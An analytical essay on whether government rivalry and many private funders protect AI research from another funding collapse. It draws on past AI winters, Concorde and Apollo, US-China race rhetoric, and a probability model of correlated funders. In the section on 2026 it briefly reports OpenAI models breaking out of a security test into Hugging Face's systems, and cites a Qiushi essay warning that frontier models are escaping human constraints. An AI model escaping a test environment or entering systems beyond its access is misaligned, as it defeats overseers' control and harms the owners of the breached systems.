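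DARPA based the Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. It promised Congress direct military applications and chose a self-driving vehicle as a test case. The work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987, then quietly let the initiative lapse and moved its computer research towards large numerical calculations. Japan's project still had more than four years to run, so the United States cut back on the technology in which it had feared Japanese leadership before it knew whether Japan would succeed.

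Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had imagined something close to this in 1984, at the height of the boom. Opening a conference panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", he warned that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, Strategic Computing collapses within five years because its vehicles fail. The Fifth Generation also fails, and the Japanese government gets out of computing at once. Every start-up fails, large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest, and researchers rename their projects because nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this scenario unlikely, and said some people were calling it an "AI Winter".

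McDermott included Japan's departure in the collapse, whereas someone who believes that rivalry sustains funding would expect Japan's continued effort to prevent one. His scenario is plausible because a rival's programme gives funders both a reason to fear falling behind and evidence about whether the technology works. Feigenbaum's campaign worked because the Japanese, who had beaten American manufacturers before, seemed to believe in intelligent computers. If the Japanese then failed, other governments would have less to fear and less reason to believe that success was possible, so rival countries could lose their enthusiasm together.

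Haigh writes that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as McDermott had described. This is roughly true of the United States, where DARPA dropped the vehicle and the expert-system industry collapsed, mostly for commercial reasons. It is less true of Japan, whose government did not abandon computing and kept the Fifth Generation going for its full ten years. The project's results impressed few outsiders, but DARPA had lost enthusiasm well before they were in. Japan's failure is therefore a weaker explanation for the fall of the Western programmes than the disappointing technology that all the programmes depended on.

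The European record also complicates the claim that the programmes faded together. ESPRIT continued until the late 1990s, but AI was only one of the many information technologies it funded, along with others such as chips, software and factory automation. An AI winter can happen without a cut in the general technology budget if money moves from AI to other fields.

That also happened in the United States. American officials and companies were as worried about Japan in 1987 as in 1983. In 1987 a group of American chip makers formed Sematech, a consortium to help them catch up with Japanese manufacturers, and the federal government soon began contributing about $100 million a year. Japan's success in memory chips was obvious even to non-experts, so the rivalry was still directing public money, but towards a technology that plainly worked.

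South Korea is the main exception to this retreat. Haigh, drawing on a 2018 article about the "spring" of Korean AI research and Hangul, the Korean alphabet, reports that AI publications and funding there rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The second winter was therefore not worldwide, although growth in South Korea did not bring American funders back. Haigh warns that English-language histories treat AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project. It is harder to say whether the Korean case supports the rivalry premise. South Korea was competing with Japan too, so rivalry may have encouraged its government, but making computers handle Korean writing was also a useful task that foreign laboratories had little reason to take on.

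### The supersonic airliner and the Moon

AI is a poor test of the premise in one respect, because in both the 1960s and the 1980s the technology did not do what its sponsors had hoped. Supersonic flight avoids this problem because it worked. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was designing its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144. In June 1963, the day after Pan American took options on Concorde, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner too. The government would pay most of the development cost, and Boeing later won the contract.

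The Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. The American supersonic airliner never got beyond a full-size mock-up. In March 1971, with both competitors flying, the Senate voted by 51 to 46 to end its funding, although the Nixon administration wanted to continue and the government had already spent close to $1 billion. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic boom, the noise at airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Their doubts were about whether the aircraft was worth having, not whether it could fly, so a rival's success could not remove them.

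Later events supported those who had opposed the American supersonic airliner. British Airways and Air France were the only airlines to fly Concorde regularly, with fourteen aircraft between them, and the Tu-144 carried passengers on only 55 flights. The American programme ended before either of these and lost its sponsor the least money. Boeing sold its slower and much larger 747 all over the world, and the fear that America would lose its lead in airliners by leaving the supersonic race proved mistaken.

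An agreement between partners, rather than rivalry, kept Britain funding Concorde. The new British government of 1964 wanted to cancel the project but found that the 1962 treaty with France had no withdrawal clause. Leaving would have exposed Britain to heavy damages.

Dafoe's theory is about selection for technologies that confer military or economic power, so it is arguably consistent with the supersonic case if the airliner gave no such advantage. But if people decide only afterwards which technologies were powerful, the theory will fit any outcome. Using it to forecast what will happen to AI requires independent reasons to think that AI is more like the railway than the supersonic airliner.

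Rivalry with the Soviet Union sustained enormous spending on Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, but the budget fell even though the programme succeeded. In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing by the end of the decade. NASA's budget reached about 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, and Apollo astronauts landed in July 1969.

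NASA's share of federal spending had already fallen to about 2.3% by the year of the landing, partly because the agency had finished most of the expensive development work. In 1970 NASA cancelled three of the remaining missions, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. By the mid-1970s NASA's share was about 1%. The Soviet Union had failed four times to launch its own Moon rocket, and it abandoned the project in 1974. The Cold War went on for another fifteen years, but nobody was racing to the Moon any more. Kennedy had set a target that the country could reach, and once it had done so, politicians struggled to justify paying for repeat visits.

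### When rivals do keep paying

The hydrogen bomb is the best example of rivalry keeping money flowing, because the American government overruled its own experts to build it. In October 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to develop the bomb, for which nobody yet had a workable design. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later. By the usual account, his main question was whether the Russians could build the bomb, and his advisers told him they could. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952, and both countries went on spending heavily on nuclear weapons for decades, even after signing arms-control treaties.

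In 1949 the American government received an unfavourable expert report on the hydrogen bomb, and Truman went ahead with the bomb anyway. After a similarly unfavourable report on machine translation in 1966, the government cut funding. The prospects for the two technologies were about equally doubtful, so they cannot explain the different decisions. Truman went ahead because of what he thought the country would lose if only the Soviets had the bomb. A Soviet monopoly might have meant defeat in war, and no amount of human effort could have replaced the weapon. If the Soviets had perfected machine translation first, American scientists could still have read Soviet journals by hiring translators.

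This consideration explains the other cases fairly well. Although supersonic airliners could clearly work, Congress ended the American programme because the worst outcome of letting Concorde lead was some lost airliner sales. Feigenbaum persuaded Washington for a few years that whoever led in expert systems would lead in computing, and funding fell once it became clear that expert systems were not that important. Believing that a prize is real therefore means believing both that the technology can work and that being without it would hurt.

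Spending is easier to end when a race has a finishing line, as Apollo had with the Moon landing. The nuclear arms race had none, because each side could always build more weapons or improve the ones it had, and neither could declare victory. AI research has no agreed finishing line either, which supports the premise that rivalry keeps money flowing. But the belief that AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage supplies one. If governments came to think that one side had won such an advantage, or that nobody could, they would lose one of their main reasons for hurrying.

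A rival's apparent success mattered less than people usually assume. It helped raise money in 1960 and 1983, when Americans had little evidence of their own and relied on foreign programmes instead, but not in 1971, when they had plenty of evidence about noise, cost and airline economics. Funders seem to give less weight to a rival's activity as they learn more about what the technology can do for them.

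Judging by these cases, how much rivalry protects AI funding depends on how governments see AI. If they regard advanced AI as Truman regarded the hydrogen bomb, they may well keep paying for it through a long run of disappointments and against expert advice. If they regard it as a valuable industry they would like to lead, the supersonic airliner is the closer precedent. Even a government of the first kind would fund whatever it thought would beat its rival, and in 1987 DARPA decided that the kind of AI it had been funding would no longer do that.

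## Whether the United States and China are racing

How well rivalry protects AI funding depends on what each government thinks it would lose by coming second. American politicians and executives often speak as if the United States and China were racing for a prize that only one can win. Many people who study Chinese policy doubt that Beijing is in such a race, and some of Washington's decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea of a race.

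### What makes a contest a race

A race needs at least two parties trying to beat each other, a finishing line that settles the contest, and a willingness on each side to put speed ahead of aims such as safety, profit or public order. Ordinary competition in products and exports has no finishing line. American and Chinese firms could both make money selling competing AI models for decades, and a firm that fell behind could recover with its next model.

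The finishing line in AI is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Reaching either one first settles the contest only if it gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise the rival gets there some months later and the competition goes on. Two governments that wrongly believed in this advantage would race just as hard as if it were real. If only one government believed in it, that country would hurry, but there would be no race.

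Dan Wang, whose book *Breakneck* compares China with the United States, is sceptical of the advantage of being first. Sam Roggeveen quotes him in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang thinks Chinese AI companies are not years behind and would probably follow closely if an American company built superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. Roggeveen points out that the wartime race for the bomb did matter, since the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. He is less sure that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. Writers in Lawfare add that AI knowledge leaks, so rivals quickly copy it, and that military AI is a continuing build-up with no fixed end.

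A country can also want to stay ahead without racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) say the dominant view in American politics is that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China, and they argue that this need not include a race to superintelligence. Much of the confusion comes from people who defend keeping a general advantage in language that suggests a race to superintelligence.

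### What Americans mean by winning

The most explicit American call for a race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only make recommendations to Congress. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the commission's 2024 report, which recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal presents AGI as a goal to reach before a rival, and its model is the wartime atomic bomb project, in which the government put speed before cost.

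The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and opens with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes this as treating AI like the space race, with a single finishing line and a single victor. The plan's measures are more commercial, and include removing regulations, building data centres faster, buying more AI for the government and exporting American chips, models and standards to allies. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Victory by that definition is a matter of market share, which either country could later gain or lose.

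Some administration officials do not think the race has a finishing line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. The government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) infer that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. This seems right, since a government that expected AGI to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to help its rival build it.

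Officials in the Biden administration came closer to racing. After ChatGPT appeared, several of them came to think that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep the lead. They concentrated on denying China advanced chips. When they left office in January 2025, Axios reported that in private they had related every move to keeping China from reaching AGI first. This was a race to the extent that officials believed getting to AGI first would be decisive and tried to slow China down, but private companies were developing the technology and nobody in government set the pace of their research.

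American statements from 2026 point in both directions. Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, supported measures to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. In September Amodei, who in January had called a substantial slowdown untenable, published an essay calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier". Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) quotes him as wanting to slow the improvement of AI models, agree common safety standards among democracies, and coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thought "pace the frontier" a hollow phrase, and Ferguson distrusted the sudden unanimity. Even so, companies indifferent to speed would have had no reason to ask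 for a slower pace, so the appeal, which first required agreement among the companies themselves, is fair evidence that they felt they were racing somebody.

### Who spread the story

The American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The consulting firm Booz Allen and a Washington think tank soon compared the contest with the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Also in 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examined the risks of such rhetoric and suggested other ways to describe AI development that would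 encourage collaboration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI policy at Cambridge, later became the best-known critic of the race narrative.

By the middle of 2018, American newspapers and magazines were writing frequently about an AI arms race. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article from that October. They reviewed 62 academic publications that use the phrase, along with policy documents, and found that people who accept it mostly cite national security, because the same AI can have civilian and military uses. Critics answer that the phrase exaggerates Chinese abilities, as American officials once exaggerated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles, and that it benefits firms that sell to the military. Some critics also think that some advocates sincerely believe in the threat.

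Firms used the race narrative partly to win government business. In 2019 Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, called for a national AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race (The Intercept, 2019). Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It is hard to say how much of the increase these warnings caused, because the military had its own reasons to want the technology.

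Companies also used the idea of a race with China to resist regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements with a similar message in 2025. When the administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and tied it to every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. By then the argument had spread beyond the industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican House member saying at a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence".

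People who promoted the idea of a race disagreed about what policy should follow from it. Anthropic wanted strict controls on chip exports so that China could not catch up. Nvidia, which makes the chips, wanted to sell them, and argued that America would win by sharing its technology with the world. The idea of a race could be used to argue both for an export ban and for lifting it, so it gives little guidance on policy. This flexibility helps explain why the idea spread so widely.

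Much of this history comes from Transformer's article, which draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and two others. The paper treats technology companies as power brokers in the contest between the two countries and argues that they used the race narrative to obtain export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The article and the paper share an author and should count as one source. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research centres that shaped the Biden administration's policy, as the article discloses. The individual episodes, such as the websites, contracts and testimony, are mostly on the public record and do not depend on interpretation.

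Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Dostert, who warned Washington about Soviet translating machines, and Feigenbaum, who warned it about Japanese expert systems, fit the description, but the programmes they described existed. People with a stake in competition can be right about a threat, and the motives of American companies do not show what the Chinese government wants.

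### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 study of the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He found that almost all the people promoting the strong version of the story were in the West, and that it did not match how the Chinese themselves framed AI development and competition. Many of its prominent promoters stood to gain investment, influence or lighter regulation. He concluded that the race to AGI that did exist was mostly among companies based in the United States.

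He did not deny that China competes in AI, or that AI could become extremely powerful. He thought it plausible that AI would at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely. This makes his argument stronger than one based on general scepticism about AI, because he took the possibility of AGI seriously and still concluded that China was not racing to build it.

The claim about how the story of a US-China race began needs different evidence from the claim about what remained true in 2025. Altman's 2017 warning of a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project is good evidence for the first claim, because nobody has since found such a project. The claim about 2025 depends on what Chinese leaders have said, where the money has gone, and whether anyone in China has gathered enough chips in one place to pursue AGI in the American way.

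### What Chinese leaders have said

Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found one passing reference in the 2017 plan that had alarmed Washington.

| Chinese document or meeting | Date | What it contains on general AI or rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | 2017 | One mention of AGI, in a line about mathematical models and theories |
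| Politburo meeting | Spring 2023 | A call to develop "通用人工智能", which can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI |
| AI+ Initiative | From 2024 | Nothing on AGI; the subject is the use of AI across industries |
| Politburo study session led by Xi Jinping | April 2025 | AI as a "strategic technology", the need to master advanced chips and basic software, and a warning of "unprecedented risks" |
| Fifteenth Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | An intention to explore ways of developing general AI |

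The Politburo's words in 2023 are the most disputed evidence. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic about a Chinese race to AGI, in which the believer cites those words as a turning point. The sceptic answers that an article in the party newspaper People's Daily soon explained the term as AI that can do several tasks, in contrast with specialised AI, and described it as still at an early stage. The party uses such articles to clarify its announcements, so this is strong evidence that the Politburo meant the term in that modest sense. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science, has also said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", but this is weaker evidence, since a government that was racing might well say the same.

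Writing in People's Daily, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison fits a government that expects AI to raise productivity over decades and to ease the strains of an ageing population. A country can lose a great deal by adopting a technology like electricity slowly, but it doesn't win by having it first. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) also describes a strategy built around long-term development goals.

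China also does not always put speed first. Baidu, a large internet company, demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until months later, after the internet regulator had finished its rules and granted a licence. If the government had believed that months could decide the future of the world, it probably would not have made its companies wait.

### Money and chips

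Chinese spending on AI is large, but it does not clearly aim at AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support over five years. Amadori and colleagues call this a government investment in AI and robotics, but it is a package of loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing from a state-owned bank. It covers robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as computing. The third round of China's national chip fund, about $47 billion, is equally ambiguous. A country whose rival had just cut off its chip imports would build chip factories even if it wanted only secure supplies for its car makers and army.

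The leading American companies make models more capable largely by using more computing power, so they gather enormous numbers of chips in a few places. Racing to AGI by the same method would require China to do likewise. ChinaTalk's sceptic estimates that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they went to many small data centres, a lot of which stood partly idle. When China's industry ministry funded work on AGI, the projects it described were to build centres with 1,024 chips each. The believer replies that American export controls caused the shortage. The controls do make a large cluster harder to build, but they do not explain why China scattered the chips it had.

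Private investors in China have not gathered the resources either. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) for cloud computing and AI equipment over three years. That is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion on capital projects in 2024. American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's. Cai Cuihong, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, cautions in an interview published as Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that this comparison leaves out Chinese government funds and so overstates the total gap.

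In April 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won the debate. But it added that if the Chinese government or its main investors began to centralise resources radically while changing their public tone, that could be a sign of a race.

### Reasons to think China might be racing

The founders of several Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said AGI is the company's destination, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive named AGI as the company's ultimate goal when announcing its investment. These companies would count as racing if they had the money. China's leaders know them well, and Xi met Liang within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025.

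Some influential people close to the government have also taken AGI seriously for years. Gao Wen, a scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, argued in a paper with several co-authors that an AGI able to improve itself could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in its abilities, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In February 2025 Gao called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". China's leaders have therefore heard from somebody they trust the argument that drives the American race. Their later policies suggest that it did not persuade them to hurry, at least in public.

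The strongest objection is to the evidence from computing power. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, point out that China's leading state-funded AI institutes are pursuing AGI in other ways, especially through embodied AI, in which systems learn by acting in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that enlarging language models will ever produce AGI. If he is right, a Chinese AGI project might not need 100,000 chips in one building, and people looking for American-style clusters could miss it. But a government that wants AGI eventually, by an unproven route and alongside many other goals, shows more ambition than urgency. It would meet the definition of racing only if it also put AGI ahead of those goals.

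There are also signs of suspicion. In 2025 the Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets under pressure or that the Americans might hold them as bargaining chips. The advice shows that Beijing thinks its AI experts know things worth protecting, but the same is true of experts in most valuable industries. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, did not yet see the secrecy or the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Their evidence is useful but limited, because outsiders cannot see what a successful secret programme hides.

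China's military is working to bring AI into weapons and command systems, where it competes directly with the US military. Armies and navies have competed like this for centuries without expecting one invention to end the contest. This competition would give defence ministries in both countries a reason to keep paying for military AI even if neither believed in AGI.

### What changed in 2026

Talk of a race now seems less confined to the West. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), Zhou Li (周 2026) describes the major countries as competing fiercely for the "commanding heights" of the future and refers to an escalating contest over models. He reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent evaluation, and that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. But the strengths he singles out are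 low prices, published weights and, for the countries that have it, cheap electricity, which matter most for winning customers. Cai similarly sees the contest moving towards how quickly and widely each country's AI spreads, although she also expects the two countries' strategies to converge, with China putting more into frontier models and basic research.

Chinese companies have moved closer to the American view of what winning the AI race would mean. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improving AI as a straightforward idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Self-improvement is supposed to turn a small lead into a permanent one, so if these companies pursue it with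 enough computing power, the race among American companies will become international, though it still won't be a race between governments.

Official language about danger changed more than official language about winning. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 钟言 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). 钟言 argued that loss of control was a real risk and called for faster governance, but firmly opposed refusing to develop or use AI. In September Beijing dismissed the alarm in Silicon Valley as "fearmongering". Early in November the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

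Then, on 16 November, 青原 (2026) warned in Qiushi itself, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter piece, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others read it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and some read the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

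The essay shows that an authoritative party journal will discuss runaway growth in AI's abilities, which the policy documents of earlier years hardly touched. Someone convinced that China is racing could take this as proof that the party now believes the race has a finish line. But the essay describes runaway growth as a danger that crosses borders and that no country can manage alone, and nowhere presents it as a prize for whoever gets there first. It doesn't call for a slowdown, and it blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs that destroy trust between the great powers. The essay could prepare readers for an agreement or for a long contest, and the talks that Trump and Xi held in Shenzhen the same week have not yet settled which.

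Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 conclusion that the race is a fiction still holds well for the Chinese government at the end of 2026. Nobody has produced good evidence that Beijing is trying to reach AGI before Washington at the expense of its other aims, and Rendall and colleagues judged in October that China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. The conclusion holds less well for Chinese companies, several of which now build models close to the American frontier. It was always harder to apply to the American side, where some officials and executives sincerely believed in the race and acted on it, though the present administration mostly competes for markets. The position could change quickly, partly because the Chinese government may decide to join a race if it keeps hearing that it is in one.

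The fact that the two governments are not racing does not make China likely to withdraw from AI. Beijing wants AI for its factories, hospitals and ageing population, and would still want it if every American laboratory closed. But most of those uses do not require the world's most capable model. If the Chinese government found older, cheaper models good enough, it could spend heavily on installing them while spending much less on frontier models, without breaking any promise it has made.

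## How independent today's many funders are

If rivalry between governments does not guarantee money for frontier models, the case against another AI winter depends largely on AI having many independent funders. AI clearly has more funders now than it had in Britain in 1973, but how independent they are depends on whether they would stop funding it for the same reasons.

### Who pays at the end of 2026

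The available figures measure different things, and adding them up would count some money several times. Fitzgerald covers all capital spending by the four largest cloud and internet companies, and Stanford's AI Index covers private investment in AI. For lenders, *Has China's AI bubble already burst?* (D'Silva, 2026) cites an Open Markets Institute estimate of the rent that cloud companies and chip makers owe or have promised to pay, a total built up over years. Nvidia (2026) reports in its quarterly accounts how much it spends on shares in other companies. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the size of Anthropic's initial public offering, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue.

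| Who pays | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | Expected capital spending in 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and other private investors | $285.9 billion | Investment in American AI companies in 2025 | Stanford's AI Index |
| Public shareholders | About $81 billion | Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | Associated Press |
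| Lenders and landlords | $3.7 trillion | Total debt and lease commitments of cloud companies and chip makers | D'Silva |
| Suppliers | $42.4 billion | Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies, six months to July 2026 | Nvidia |
| Customers | $10 billion | OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | The Next Web |

The cloud companies are the best evidence that AI's funders are independent. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, Google about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion. If Amazon stopped, the other three would still spend about $500 billion. All four earn most of their money from older businesses such as advertising, shopping and software, so they can keep building data centres for a while even if AI makes no profit.

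They have less room to do this than they had two years ago, when they spent about a third as much. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that investors are watching closely for returns on the spending. Sina's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) ("Google plunges, Amazon bleeds cash, Microsoft issues bonds") describes customers queueing for computing capacity, with orders running into 2028, at companies whose free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, has turned negative. A company in that position needs money from lenders or shareholders to keep building at the same rate, so their doubts start to matter. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found strong demand and enormous spending in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. But Alphabet, which owns Google, lost nearly $500 billion of market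 value that week because investors worried about its cash flow, D'Silva writes.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, often buy into AI companies in the same funding rounds as venture funds, so their share is hard to separate from the private total. Venture funds want to sell their stakes at a profit some years later, usually to a larger company or on the stock market, so what they will pay now depends on what they think others will pay then.

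Customers seem to be the most independent funders, because a firm that saves money by using AI has no reason to stop when share prices fall. But customers don't yet cover the costs. OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter when it took in $10 billion, so customers paid for a little under half of what it spent. D'Silva estimates that customers will spend only $64 billion on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and code) in 2026, while the industry would need about $600 billion a year for an adequate return on its hardware. Both numbers look out of date, since OpenAI alone now takes in $10 billion a quarter and spending on hardware has also risen steeply, but the gap is probably still large.

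Several of these funders also pay one another. A pension fund buys shares in an AI developer, the developer rents computers from a cloud company, the cloud company borrows to build a data centre and fills it with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia buys shares in another developer. The same dollar can appear in four rows of the table. Funders who support a laboratory side by side can make up for one another's departure, but funders in a chain cannot, because each depends on the one before. If each of three links independently had a 20% chance of breaking, the chain would break about half the time. AI funding combines both arrangements, and the share that runs in chains has grown as the cloud companies have come to need outside money.

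### Ten funders, one shock

Even when funders give money separately, it matters a great deal whether they decide independently. In an invented case, ten funders give equal amounts and each has a 20% chance of leaving. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten leave is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, and the chance that at least half leave is about 3.3%.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a common shock, such as a sudden loss of faith in AI's profits, in which each funder leaves with probability 0.9. Each funder's overall chance of leaving stays at 20% if its chance of leaving without a shock is 12.2%, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.122 ≈ 0.2. On average two funders still leave, but the chance that all ten leave rises to about 3.5%, some 340,000 times the independent figure. Almost all of that chance comes from the shock, in which all ten leave with probability 0.9¹⁰, or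 about 0.35.

The 10% is arbitrary, so the table also gives results for a 2% chance of a shock, again with the average held at 20%.

| | Independent funders | 2% chance of a common shock | 10% chance of a common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number who leave | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half or more leave | 3.3% | 4.4% | 10.4% |
| All ten leave | 0.00001% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Even a rare shared shock accounts for nearly all the risk of losing every funder. It adds much less to the risk of losing half of them, because that can also happen through ordinary bad luck.

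Statisticians describe this with correlation, which is 0 if the funders' decisions are independent and 1 if they always decide alike. In the example with a 10% shock, the correlation between any two funders is the variance that the shock causes in their chance of leaving, 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.078² = 0.054, divided by the variance of a single funder's decision, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The result is about 0.34. If each pair of N funders has a correlation of ρ, the share who leave varies as much as it would among N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent funders. Ten funders with a correlation of 0.34 are therefore equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones.

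Adding more funders with the same correlation, ρ, barely helps. A hundred would be equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones, and the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is also about 2.9. An eleventh funder would add much more safety by having different reasons for leaving than by bringing more money.

The shock also makes quiet periods misleading. When there is no shock, each funder leaves with a probability of only 12.2%, so an observer who had seen only quiet periods would think the funders steadier than they are. AI investment has risen quickly since 2023, but both independent and closely linked funders would produce such a rise until something went wrong. Telling the two apart in advance requires looking for links between the funders.

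### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Funders are most obviously linked when one has promised to pay another's bills. This often happens through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees its customers. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent did this around 2000 and lost heavily when their customers went bankrupt. In AI the main supplier is Nvidia, and its largest arrangement of this kind is for a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has signed a twenty-year lease. Lenders might well doubt that OpenAI, which is losing money, can pay rent until the late 2040s, so Nvidia has backed the lease with its own credit.

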